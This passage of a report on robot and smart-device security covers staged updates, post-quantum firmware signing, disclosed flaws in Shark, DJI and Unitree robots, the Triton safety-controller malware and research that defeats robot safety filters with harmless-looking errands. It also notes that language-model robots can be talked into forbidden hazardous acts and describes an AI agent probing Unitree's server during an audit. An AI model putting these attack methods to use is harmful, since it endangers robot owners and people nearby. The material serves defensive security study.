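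In the other case, Jeep sent an over-the-air update to some of its 4xe plug-in hybrids in October 2025, and owners reported that their cars lost drive power afterwards, in some cases on the road. Jeep withdrew the update and issued a corrected one. A rollback that relies on start-up tests offers little help here, because a car can pass every test and fail later at speed. A sensible trial for a robot would include walking or driving in an empty area before the robot keeps the new version.

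### Releasing in stages

A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad update without requiring anyone to predict the fault. If a server updates 20,000 robots an hour in a fleet of 200,000, and engineers notice a fault after three hours, 60,000 robots already have it. If the maker instead updates 1% of the fleet first and waits, the fault reaches 2,000.

The maker has to wait long enough for faults to appear before widening the rollout, though. If a fault takes three hours to show and the first stage lasts one hour, the update reaches the wider fleet before anyone sees the problem. Some faults appear only when a battery runs low or a log file fills up, which can take days.

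Small stages also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one robot in 1,000, the maker can expect two failures in a first stage of 2,000 robots, with about a 14% chance of seeing none. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance of seeing none is about 82%, and about 20 robots will fail once the whole fleet has the update. Twenty humanoids falling over in homes would be much more serious than 20 failed vacuum cleaners, so a maker of heavy robots needs a larger first stage or several stages of increasing size. The first stage should also include every hardware version, because a fault may depend on a particular motor or camera.

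An attacker who controls the fleet server can skip the stages, and malicious software can stay inactive until every robot has installed it, so staging works best against honest mistakes. When an update repairs a flaw that attackers are already using, staging also leaves 198,000 robots exposed while the maker watches the first 2,000. In that case a maker can reasonably shorten the wait from days to hours, but dropping it risks a mass failure like the one CrowdStrike caused.

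### The NSA's warning about signatures

Everything so far assumes that nobody can forge a signature without the signing key. Most devices now use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. Every robot contains the matching public key, and someone who buys a robot may be able to read it. That is harmless only as long as nobody can calculate the signing key from the public key, which a powerful enough quantum computer could do. Post-quantum algorithms are replacements based on problems that no known quantum method can solve quickly.

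On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, the computers used for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information, to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. According to the notice, quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the algorithms behind firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device’s operational lifetime". Buyers who neglect this when they choose equipment may have to replace the hardware later. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* adds that the agency wants new systems to have spare memory and processing power for future algorithms.

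A separate NSA advisory gives administrators six steps for moving to post-quantum cryptography. The first is to list every use of cryptography, including software signing. Later steps include setting up new roots of trust and re-signing software and firmware with the new algorithms, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. TecnoAndroid's *NSA, sei passi per accelerare la crittografia post quantistica* notes that the re-signing covers update packages, and that administrators should remove outdated trust anchors from their settings. Removing them is essential because a robot that accepts either an old or a new signature is only as safe as the weaker of the two.

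The agency's stated reason was that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in current use. Yet in a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. The agencies didn't name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

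The two statements are compatible. The joint statement is about danger now, while the notice is largely about equipment that will still be running in ten years, which a maker has to consider when designing a robot. But outsiders can't tell how much has changed. The undisclosed discovery might concern signatures, or only the encryption of messages, or an algorithm that few robots use. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who was briefed on the discovery and called it "a big deal" but gave no details.

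Several news reports link the warning to a result that Anthropic, an American AI company, had published two days earlier. A US official said the notice concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Anthropic's result is a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, including ML-DSA, a signature algorithm that a robot maker might well choose as a replacement. Cryptographers who examined the result think a practical attack is still very far off. One of them, Daniele Micciancio, pointed out that organisations that stopped migrating would be left with methods such as RSA, which take far fewer quantum resources to break, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*.

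Firmware makers can avoid this dispute by using LMS or XMSS, two algorithms that the NSA has approved specifically for software and firmware signatures, according to conference slides by Stern (2026). Both rely on hash functions, the kind of calculation that produces a file's fingerprint, and do not use the mathematics that Anthropic studied. However, each key can produce only a limited number of signatures, and the signer must never use the same part of the key twice, because a forger could exploit the repetition. A maker that releases a few updates a month can work within the limit if it keeps a reliable count of the signatures it has made.

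The day after the NSA notice, the US standards institute, NIST (2026), issued a statement on the recent research. Fakti.bg's *Why the World Is Rushing to Change Its Encryption* (2026) reports that NIST remained confident in its post-quantum standards but asked organisations to adopt them faster, starting with their most sensitive systems. The Russian-language article *В США призвали быстрее переводить важную защиту на новые правила* (2026) adds that NIST promised a stricter timetable for retiring the old algorithms, without giving a date for it.

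*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a NIST report from October 2026 (Moody, Perlner and colleagues), contains the existing timetable. It sets a federal milestone of 2031 for digital signatures and disallows quantum-vulnerable algorithms after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). National security systems have less time, as ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports. New commercial ones must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and older ones that can't run them face removal by 2030. A military robot could fall under these rules, but a household robot doesn't, so its maker can keep selling hardware that accepts only RSA or elliptic-curve signatures.

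### Robots that can't change their root of trust

Makers often burn the root of trust's public key, or a hash of it, into the processor using fuses that can't be reset. The code that uses the key to check signatures is usually permanent too. This prevents an intruder with root access from replacing the key, but it also prevents the maker from changing the signature algorithm.

Someone who learned to forge signatures under that algorithm could calculate the signing key from the public one and sign whatever they liked, without stealing anything. A two-of-three rule wouldn't help if all three keys used the same algorithm, because the attacker could calculate two keys as easily as one. The NSA calls this type of threat "trust now, exploit later", according to ExecutiveGov. A robot sold in 2027 with a ten-year life would still be checking signatures in 2037, two years after NIST's cut-off for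 the old algorithms.

The maker could still fix part of the system. The program that checks downloaded updates is ordinary software on the main computer, so an update can make it require a post-quantum signature. That would stop attackers from installing forged updates over the network. The processor's start-up check would remain weak, however, and an intruder who got root access through some other flaw could install a forged bootloader that passes it. The bootloader could give the intruder lasting access by surviving restarts and later updates, and could falsely report to the fleet server that all was well.

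The update that introduces the new algorithm also has to reach each robot before anyone can forge the old signature, because the robot uses that signature to check the update. After that, a robot that missed the update because it spent two years in storage has no way to distinguish the maker's update from an attacker's. Somebody would have to install the update by hand from a trusted source.

Limited hardware can also hinder the move to post-quantum signatures. An ML-DSA signature at the strength the NSA requires takes up 4,627 bytes, against 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. A robot's main computer can easily handle the extra size, but it can strain a small motor controller. Hardware is a constraint on ordinary PCs too. According to *В США призвали быстрее переводить важную защиту на новые правила*, Microsoft plans to turn on post-quantum start-up checks by default only from its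 2028 release cycle, on new machines with at least 256 kilobytes of a certain kind of permanent memory, so older boards may not qualify.

The NSA advises isolating systems that can't change and monitoring their traffic. An owner could follow this advice by taking the robot off the internet. It is better to act before the robot is built, when its maker can choose a processor whose start-up code already accepts a hash-based signature, or one that requires both an old and a new type of signature, so that an attacker has to break both.

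### Is it safer to update or to leave a robot alone?

The argument against updating over the air is that the owner has to trust whoever controls the build server and the signing process, with no practical way to inspect what arrives. An update may make a safe robot unsafe. In a factory, a software change may also require repeating part of the safety assessment. An operator with a stable, isolated system has good reason to refuse over-the-air updates.

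A connected robot that gets no updates keeps every flaw it shipped with, while attackers learn more about those flaws. Publishing a fix can make things worse for robots that don't receive it, since anyone can compare the old and new software to find out what was fixed. Sending technicians to update robots in person is slow. If 200 technicians each update ten robots a day, a fleet of 200,000 takes 100 days, while a staged over-the-air rollout could finish within a week.

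Refusing updates also closes only one route into a robot. If the robot still accepts commands from the fleet server, a flaw in the program that receives them may give an intruder as much control as a forged update would. The robot is then still exposed to most of the risk of being connected, without the repairs that updates would deliver.

For a robot that stays online, the case for over-the-air updates is much stronger than the case against, as long as the maker signs updates properly, releases them in stages and lets the robot return to the previous version. The case is weaker for a robot on an isolated network, where a technician can bring a tested update a few times a year, and weakest for the safety controller, whose program should seldom need to change.

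None of this helps if the maker doesn't send the fix, as the outdated ROS 2 release on Mayoral-Vilches's G1 shows.

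## How secure are the connected home devices and robots sold so far?

Many connected home devices and robots are sold with flaws that ordinary care would have prevented. Often the device or its maker's server doesn't check who is sending a command or whether that sender is allowed to.

### Why cheap devices are weak

A maker earns money when it sells a device, but security updates cost money for as long as people use it. In *Smart Home Security & Privacy*, a university lecture on hacking household devices, Giese (2021) summarized the problem as "Security does not pay". He pointed out that a washing machine lasts 7 to 13 years. The owner has no reason to replace it while it works, and the maker has no reason to keep supporting it.

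Thin profit margins make this worse, but they are only part of the explanation. If a security team cost $1 million a year, that would be 10 cents per device for a fleet of 10 million vacuums and $50 per robot for a fleet of 20,000 humanoids. The largest vacuum makers could easily afford such a team, but few customers would pay extra for it or notice that it was missing.

Buyers can't judge a product's security by using it. Giese described a home alarm that sent its traffic unencrypted and relied only on its serial number for protection, so strangers could take it over remotely. It still had many positive reviews.

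Shared default passwords also save money, because the factory can load identical software onto every device and the support line can give every caller the same password. But anyone who buys one device then knows the password to every other one whose owner hasn't changed it, and many owners never do.

### Mirai, and what has changed since

In 2016, a worm called Mirai took over internet cameras, video recorders and home routers. A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine without human action. Mirai searched the internet for devices that answered and tried a short list of factory passwords on them, and each device it captured joined the search. The captured devices formed a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that take orders from an attacker. At its height, the botnet had roughly 600,000 devices. That October, attackers used Mirai to flood Dyn, a company that helped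 browsers find websites, with traffic, and Twitter, Netflix and other large sites became hard to reach for much of a day.

Most owners had little reason to act because their cameras kept working while Mirai used them to attack others. Restarting a device cleared Mirai from its memory, but Mirai could reinfect it within minutes if the password hadn't changed. Seven years later, Giese (2023), in *Nullcon 101 IoT Reversing*, still used Mirai as his example of how developers and customers together make devices vulnerable.

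Some security practices have improved. Since 2020, California has required connected devices with a login to have either a unique password or a setup step that makes the owner choose one. Britain banned universal default passwords in 2024 and made sellers state how long a product will get security updates. Most home robots sit behind a router, so a stranger usually can't find them by searching the internet. Many robots identify themselves with a digital certificate, a kind of electronic identity card, instead of a password.

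These changes block Mirai's method on most new home devices. But the maker's server is connected to every device in the fleet, so a missing check on the server can expose all of them at once, even those behind a good firewall.

### One certificate, many vacuums

A researcher who calls himself tokay0 took apart a Shark robot vacuum and extracted the certificate it used to log in to its maker's fleet server. The maker, SharkNinja, runs that server on computers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The server stores a small record of each vacuum's settings and pending commands, and a vacuum should be able to open only its own record. Malwarebytes's *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares this intended arrangement to a private inbox for each vacuum. SharkNinja hadn't restricted access this way, so tokay0 could use one vacuum's certificate to read other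 vacuums' messages and leave commands for them.

The vacuums ran such commands with root access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, tokay0 tested the method only on vacuums he had bought. One was a different model from the vacuum that supplied the certificate, and he could watch live video from its camera. The flaw also exposed stored maps of the home and unencrypted Wi-Fi passwords.

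A tester at the security firm Finite State, quoted in Rogerson (2026), *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, called the flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". Authentication means establishing who is connecting, and authorisation means deciding what they may do. SharkNinja's server verified each certificate but let its holder communicate with the whole fleet in that region.

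Over 24 hours, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers in one of AWS's 39 separate regions. Of the vacuums with those serial numbers, 673,816 (44%) responded to a probe in a way linked to the command feature. CyberInsider's headline, *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), goes further than these results. A response shows that a vacuum was online and had some form of the feature, but not that a command would have worked on that model. Nobody has shown that an attacker took over any of these vacuums.

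The count could also understate exposure, because it leaves out vacuums that were switched off that day and those in other regions. The stolen certificate worked only in its own region, but someone could presumably have bought a vacuum registered in another. The figure of about 674,000 is best read as a rough estimate of how many vacuums in one region an attacker might have been able to command.

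SharkNinja received the researcher's private report on 1 March 2026 and acknowledged it on 12 March. On 3 July it promised a fix by 10 July, but it missed that date. The researcher published on 13 July, 134 days after reporting the flaw. On 20 July SharkNinja fixed it on its server, so owners didn't have to install anything. Publicity probably helped bring about the fix, although the earlier promise suggests that work had already begun. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

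DJI, the Chinese drone maker, had a similar failure in February 2026. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated, and found that he could also access thousands of other people's vacuums. Tom's Hardware reports that the flaw affected roughly 6,700 vacuums and exposed camera pictures, sound and floor plans. DJI fixed the flaw within weeks and later paid him $30,000.

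An owner could have done little about either flaw. Owners are often advised to put smart devices on a separate Wi-Fi network. This helps protect a laptop from a hijacked vacuum, but it doesn't block commands that reach the vacuum through its maker's server. To avoid those, the owner would have had to take the vacuum offline.

### Unitree's robots from 2025 to 2026

Researchers have published more about Unitree's robots than about most others. Mayoral-Vilches says in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that this is because the robots are available and affordable. So a long list of flaws in Unitree's products is poor evidence that they are less secure than robots researchers can't buy.

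The series began in March 2025 with Unitree's Go1 robot dog. According to the official description of the flaw, reproduced on the vulnerability search engine Vulners, an undocumented channel gave complete remote control to Unitree and anyone else with the right access key. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* adds that an intruder could locate the robots worldwide and watch live camera footage without logging in. If owners had kept the default password, the intruder could also take full control, much as Mirai did with cameras nine years earlier.

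#### UniPwn, September 2025

On 20 September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw they named UniPwn. It affected two robot dogs, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. The flaw was in the Bluetooth exchange that gives a new robot its Wi-Fi details. The robots encrypted this exchange, but they all used the same key, which Makris had already published in July. The robots also did not check that the Wi-Fi details contained nothing else. As a result, a stranger within Bluetooth range could gain root access.

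The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot. Makris said an attacker could do much more, such as installing hidden software that copies data and prevents the robot from accepting new firmware. The maker might then be unable to install a fix.

Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May. They made little progress, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2 at the time. Makris said that he had tried to warn them before publishing and that they had ignored him.

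#### The G1 audit

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) examined the G1 in a short paper, *Cybersecurity AI*. They acknowledge that their limited inspection couldn't confirm the claim in Mayoral-Vilches's longer report that the robot sends sound and pictures to Unitree's servers.

There is stronger evidence of a privacy problem on the local network. The G1's programs exchange messages without encryption, including the microphone's sound, the camera's pictures and the laser scanner's measurements. According to the paper, someone on the same network can collect them just by listening to the traffic. The program that handles conversations also doesn't check the identity of the server it connects to, so someone in the right place on the network might be able to pose as Unitree.

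Despite all this, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. They compare it with an "industry average" that falls short on almost every feature, but they don't say which robots they averaged. They also credit the G1 with having no secrets built into its software, although the same paper describes keys built into every unit. Unitree's engineers did encrypt the robot's settings and may deserve the praise, but the comparison isn't a reliable ranking.

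#### The Go2 flaws, February 2026

Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, and a colleague bought a Go2 robot and spent seven days on it. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two flaws. In software version 1.1.7, the robot accepted programs over its local network without checking who had sent them, and ran them with root access (CVE-2026-27509). In version 1.1.11, it accepted ready-made actions stored in the owner's phone app without checking whether somebody had altered them (CVE-2026-27510). In both demonstrations, the planted program stayed on the robot and started when someone pressed a button on the handheld controller.

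#### UniBLEed, August 2026

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 EDU, the research and teaching version of the humanoid. He published the result, UniBLEed, on 27 August 2026. The Hacker News's *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two separate ways to gain root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement.

One of them, CVE-2026-76639, requires a connection to the robot's network and exploits poor checking of files sent to the robot's chat program. The other, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth. The robot accepted the first setup message from any nearby device without pairing. To go further, an intruder needed that robot's secret key, which the robot gave out only in encrypted form. Only Unitree's server could decrypt the key, but it did so for anyone with a Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot.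 With the key, Laflamme could exploit a memory error in the robot's Wi-Fi setup software to take over the robot.

Each Unitree robot now had its own key, an improvement on the shared key behind UniPwn. But the company lost most of the benefit because its server had the same kind of flaw as SharkNinja's and gave people access to robots they didn't own.

The Russian security magazine Хакер reports in *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots with firmware versions from 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the Bluetooth route, which requires the attacker to be nearby, 7.7 out of 10 for severity. Other Unitree models may share the flaws, but this is unconfirmed.

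Unitree handled this report much better than the one in 2025. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the company added the ownership check to its server within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. Modern Robotics & A.I. later put the total at $6,700. Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal. Mayoral-Vilches, citing an earlier review, says the industry usually takes several years to fix known flaws.

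The server change blocked the route that Laflamme had demonstrated. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained before the change. The flaws in the robot's software needed new firmware, and on 28 August The Hacker News couldn't verify that any released version contained the fix. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in December that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. That version reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme hadn't checked it. There is no public figure for how many owners have installed it.

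### Could one robot infect the next?

UniPwn and UniBLEed both work over Bluetooth, and the G1 has its own Bluetooth radio, so a compromised robot could attack others nearby. Researchers call such flaws "wormable". Makris and Finisterre described this spread as a possibility for UniPwn, but their published demonstration only restarted a robot. Laflamme tested such spread with UniBLEed on two G1s in the same room.

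His test showed that one robot could take over another without a person directing the attack. It used only two robots, so it didn't show whether the second could infect a third and so on, as a worm must, through walls and across robots with different software. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* lists several things that would slow a worm, including distance, the mix of firmware versions and how quickly the maker sends out fixes.

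Distance matters most while humanoids are rare, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten vulnerable robots work at each site, close enough together that a worm in one soon reaches the rest. Suppose also that each robot has a 2% chance of visiting another such site before its owner removes the worm. An infected site then starts 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 new infections at other sites on average, and the whole outbreak reaches

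sites = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

That is about 12 or 13 robots. If the chance of a visit rises above 10%, each infected site infects more than one other on average, and the worm can keep spreading. A rental company that took its robots to a different event every weekend might pass that threshold, while a laboratory whose robots never leave the building adds nothing to the spread.

An attack through the fleet server doesn't depend on where the robots are. At 1,000 commands a second, an intruder could have taken a little over 11 minutes to reach all 673,816 Shark vacuums that answered, if SharkNinja hadn't noticed the traffic and blocked it. A server flaw is therefore normally a greater danger to a large fleet than a worm.

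The server is also the quickest place to fix a flaw. UniBLEed needed Unitree's server to release each robot's key, so Unitree could stop the demonstrated worm everywhere by changing that server. A server change couldn't fix UniPwn because the shared key was stored in the robots themselves, so each one needed new software.

The two kinds of spread could also combine, because a robot taken over by Bluetooth still has its own login for the fleet server. In the G1 audit, the AI agent on the robot tried to log in to Unitree's server anonymously and was refused. The agent also prepared a login with the robot's own certificate, but the researchers did not try it, for ethical reasons. The audit therefore did not test whether one G1's certificate would have reached other robots, as the Shark certificate did. If it would, an intruder within Bluetooth range of one robot could reach the whole fleet.

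### Factory arms and research software

Flaws of this type also occur in expensive, established products. Universal Robots, whose arms work beside people in factories, fixed one in the arms' operating software, PolyScope 5, with version 5.25.1. The flaw, CVE-2026-8153, let anyone who could reach a certain network service on the robot run commands without logging in. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10, and no known attack has used it.

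The score reflects how bad an attack could be and how little the attack requires once the attacker can reach the service, but not how many robots an attacker can reach. A factory that keeps its robots on a separate network is in little danger from outside. If the robots share a network with office computers, malicious software on one of those computers could be enough to attack them. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity agency, reports that a similar lack of a login also exposed the emergency stop command in a Ghost Robotics robot dog.

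LeRobot, an open-source toolkit from the AI company Hugging Face, had a related weakness. When a robot can't carry enough computing power for the AI model that controls it, LeRobot can run the model on another computer, which receives data from the robot and sends back movements. According to an April 2026 listing on Vulners (EUVD-2026-25292), the programs at both ends accepted data over connections with no login or encryption, and unpacked it with a method that can run code hidden in the data. LeRobot is mainly a research tool, so probably few robots were exposed, but a company that builds a product from research code can easily copy such a flaw into the product.

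Robots run by language models have a further weakness, because people can sometimes talk them into hazardous acts that their instructions forbid.

### What a count of known flaws can show

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database on 2 December 2026. It collects disclosed flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. The security firm VicOne helped to build it, and VicOne's researchers also organise the group's Robotic Hacking Village, according to the description on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions. VicOne sells security products, so it benefits if people worry about robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports these figures from the database's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

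| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open to attack over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 (robots, drones and AI software) | 79.1% |
| Open to attack over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 (robots only) | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 (robots only) | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 (robots only) | 31.8% |

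The 79.1% figure covers much more than robots. Only eight of the 1,134 flaws required someone to touch the hardware, so physical locks would have protected against very few of them. Another 229 presumably required some access to the machine's software first, such as an ordinary user's login. The physical safety figure is the group's own judgement, not a count of actual injuries or attacks.

About half of the robot flaws had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of those in AI software. This may be partly because fixes to AI software are easier to confirm. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can look up the correction, while a robot maker may repair a flaw without announcing it. It can also be unclear whether a fix works. A new version reportedly fixes UniBLEed, for example, but the discoverer hasn't checked it. Even if the maker has fixed a flaw, an owner who can't confirm the fix doesn't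 know whether the robot is safe to connect.

Totals of reported flaws depend heavily on what the compilers include. The security company IOActive (2026) says it found nearly 50 flaws in just over a dozen robots in 2017. By 2020, according to Mayoral-Vilches, researchers had classified more than 1,000 in robotic systems, yet the new database has only 255 robot-specific records. The gap must come from differences in what was counted. When an earlier database opened, a commenter in the forum thread *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* asked whether its figures included faults in test-only code, which customers never receive.

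Lists of disclosed flaws also omit some of the easiest ways to break in. In a review of American water equipment, Unitronics, which makes industrial controllers, had only two relevant security advisories, while Rockwell Automation had 58. But TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports that attackers used default or missing passwords to compromise at least 75 Unitronics controllers between November 2023 and January 2024. Although these attacks hit water systems rather than household devices, a robot maker could likewise have few disclosed flaws and a widely known password. The lists can also omit flaws on a maker's servers. According to tokay0, SharkNinja questioned whether its flaw deserved a CVE number.

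The number of known flaws will probably rise, because AI tools make them easier to find. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) examined a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot, and argue that such tools now do work that used to require deep knowledge of robots. Mayoral-Vilches's company develops one of these tools, but Azdoufal's experience with his DJI vacuum independently supports the claim. In tests that Anthropic published in December 2026, its Claude models found 11 of 21 previously known bugs without hints, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Makers can use the same tools to look for flaws before they sell a robot. Easier searching may explain much of any rapid increase in known flaws over the next few years, so the increase would not necessarily mean that robots had become less secure.

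## Has an attack or fault over a network ever disabled a safety stop?

In 2017, attackers put malicious code into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and the plant shut down safely. This is the only real attack in the table below, which lists cases from the strongest evidence to the weakest. None of the cases shows anyone remotely defeating a certified, hard-wired emergency stop on a robot.

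| Case | Kind of evidence | Point reached | Would a wired stop still have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton malware in a petrochemical plant | Attack in use | Decision: the safety controllers' firmware | Only if its wiring bypassed those controllers |
| Agility's Digit losing contact with its safety controller | Fault in a maker's robot | Decision: the link to the controller | Yes, but cutting the power makes a humanoid fall |
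| Software safety filters on a Unitree G1 | Laboratory demonstration | Automatic collision avoidance | Yes, if someone pressed it in time |
| Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 | Published flaws | Request: the operator's link to the robot | Yes, if the robot has one that is independent of the app |
| Figure AI's humanoids | Allegation in a lawsuit | None: the dispute is about whether the stop was adequate | Not applicable |

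The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. Humanoids are new, and most work away from the public. Researchers who gain root access to a robot often publish without testing its safety circuit, since a failed test can wreck an expensive machine. Companies that suffer an attack may keep quiet about it.

A better reason to trust the wiring is that no network message can close the button's contacts again once someone has pressed it. But if the contacts lead to a programmable safety controller instead of a simple relay, stopping the robot also depends on the controller's firmware, which is what the attackers changed in Saudi Arabia.

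### Triton: malicious code in a safety controller

A petrochemical plant usually has one set of controllers to run its process and a separate set to shut the process down if it becomes dangerous. The second set does roughly the same job as a robot's safety controller. According to IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, attackers used malware called Triton against one plant's safety controllers in June 2017 and again in August.

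The US government attributes Triton to TsNIIKhM, a research institute controlled by the Russian government. Earlier, SecurityWeek reported that CyberX, an industrial security company, thought Iran was probably responsible.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which calls the Triton malware HatMan, describes its two parts in *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan*. One part ran on an ordinary PC and communicated with the safety controller. The other was a program that the PC loaded into the controller, which let the attackers read and change the controller's memory and run more code there by sending it messages over the network. CISA explains in an update that Triton altered the copy of the firmware in the controller's working memory.

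The attackers had therefore gained control of the controller's shutdown logic. They could in principle have made the controller fail to respond to a dangerous reading, even with every sensor and shutdown valve working. A manual shutdown button would still have worked if it was wired directly to the valves or the power supply, but not if its signal went through the same controller.

The plant shut down, and the security companies FireEye and Dragos attributed the shutdown to the Triton malware, according to SecurityWeek. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university course notes, describes the attack as a failure because the safety system brought the plant to a safe halt. CISA warned that the malware might contain bugs, which would fit this outcome. Engineers design safety controllers to stop the plant when the controllers themselves have a fault, so code that runs badly in one is more likely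 to halt the plant than to leave it unprotected.

The shutdown is good evidence for that kind of design, but it doesn't show that the controllers could recognise an attack. Malware that ran without errors might have stayed hidden until an emergency and then prevented a shutdown.

The attack was possible because the controllers accepted new code over a network and the attackers could reach a computer that could send it. Separating the safety controllers from the process controllers gave little protection against someone who could reach both.

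IC3 says that Triton's makers designed it for one controller model running a small range of firmware versions, so it probably would not have worked at a plant with different equipment. This is less of an obstacle in a robot fleet, because over-the-air updates tend to keep every robot of a model on the same firmware. Malware written for one robot's safety controller could therefore work on thousands of others. The attacker would still need a way to reach them, and a fleet server might provide one.

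Factory robots have shown a similar weakness in the laboratory. Surve and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered robots' firmware and settings, reaching the same part of the system as Triton did or the safety limits that part relies on. These experiments are weaker evidence than Triton because the researchers had physical access to the robots and no one was trying to keep them out. But they are more relevant here because people are beside robot arms more often than shutdown valves.

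### When the connection simply fails

A network fault can also affect a stop without an attacker. Agility's Digit fell after losing contact with its external safety controller. The lost signal triggered a stop that was itself dangerous, rather than disabling the stop function.

That kind of fault is at least obvious. A fault that silently disabled the stop, such as a wrong timeout in a settings file, might go unnoticed for months. Operators can find such faults only by testing the stop regularly, including after updates.

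### Making a safety filter fail with permitted requests

An emergency stop needs a person to notice the danger and trigger it. Robot designers would rather have the robot avoid the collision by itself, and one way to do that is with a safety filter. This program checks each movement command before it reaches the motors and changes any command that would bring the robot too close to an obstacle. Some filters come with a mathematical proof that the robot will stay safe under certain conditions.

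In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) made seven such filters fail without breaking into anything. They considered a robot that takes requests from several people, such as a hospital robot that delivers medicine. While it is on its way to a patient, a visitor asks for a glass of water, and the robot fetches it before finishing the delivery. The attacker chooses an errand that leaves the robot's arm at a position or speed that is bad for the rest of its original task.

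The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it met three conditions:

- The robot can complete the original task when nobody interrupts it.
- It can also complete the added errand.
- It fails at the original task if it does the errand first.

These conditions rule out obviously dangerous requests. A filter or human supervisor checking each request separately would find nothing wrong with either.

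#### Why the filters fail

Many of these filters calculate a single number, the safety index, for each obstacle. A simple version is

index = minimum distance − actual distance + k × approach speed

where k is a number of seconds that the designer chooses. A faster approach raises the index, so the filter acts earlier. In the Safe Set Algorithm, one of the seven filters, a negative index means that the robot can move as it likes. If the index becomes positive, the filter has to bring it down at a fixed minimum rate, which Bao and colleagues call the escape rate.

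An example with invented numbers shows why that rate is hard to choose. Suppose the minimum distance is 0.05 m, k is 0.5 seconds, and the arm can brake at no more than 6 m/s². When the filter activates, the arm is 0.3 m from an obstacle and approaching it at 1 m/s, so the index is 0.05 − 0.3 + 0.5, or 0.25.

| Escape rate | Braking needed at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 2.2 m/s² | The arm hits the obstacle after about half a second |
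| 1 m/s | 4 m/s² | The arm turns back about 0.15 m from the obstacle |
| 3 m/s | 8 m/s² | The arm can't brake that hard, so the filter finds no valid command |

At the lowest rate, the filter makes the index fall steadily, as its designer intended, but the arm still hits the obstacle. The proof covers the index, and a falling index doesn't guarantee that the arm stops in time. At the highest rate, the filter issues commands the motors can't execute. Only rates between about 0.25 and 2 m/s work in this example.

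The range also depends on how the arm was moving when the filter activated. If the arm had been approaching at 0.5 m/s from the same distance, the index would have been zero, and even the lowest rate in the table would have kept it clear of the obstacle. An added errand can change that starting speed, as well as the arm's posture, which affects how hard the arm can brake.

Bao and colleagues saw both kinds of failure in one simulated case. The task made the robot's right arm approach an obstacle too fast for the Safe Set Algorithm's setting. Raising the escape rate prevented the collision up to a certain value, beyond which the attack worked again. With the rate set to 20, the part of the arm closest to the obstacle switched from the wrist to the elbow during the movement. The robot had less control over the new closest point, and the filter could no longer find a command that met its requirement.

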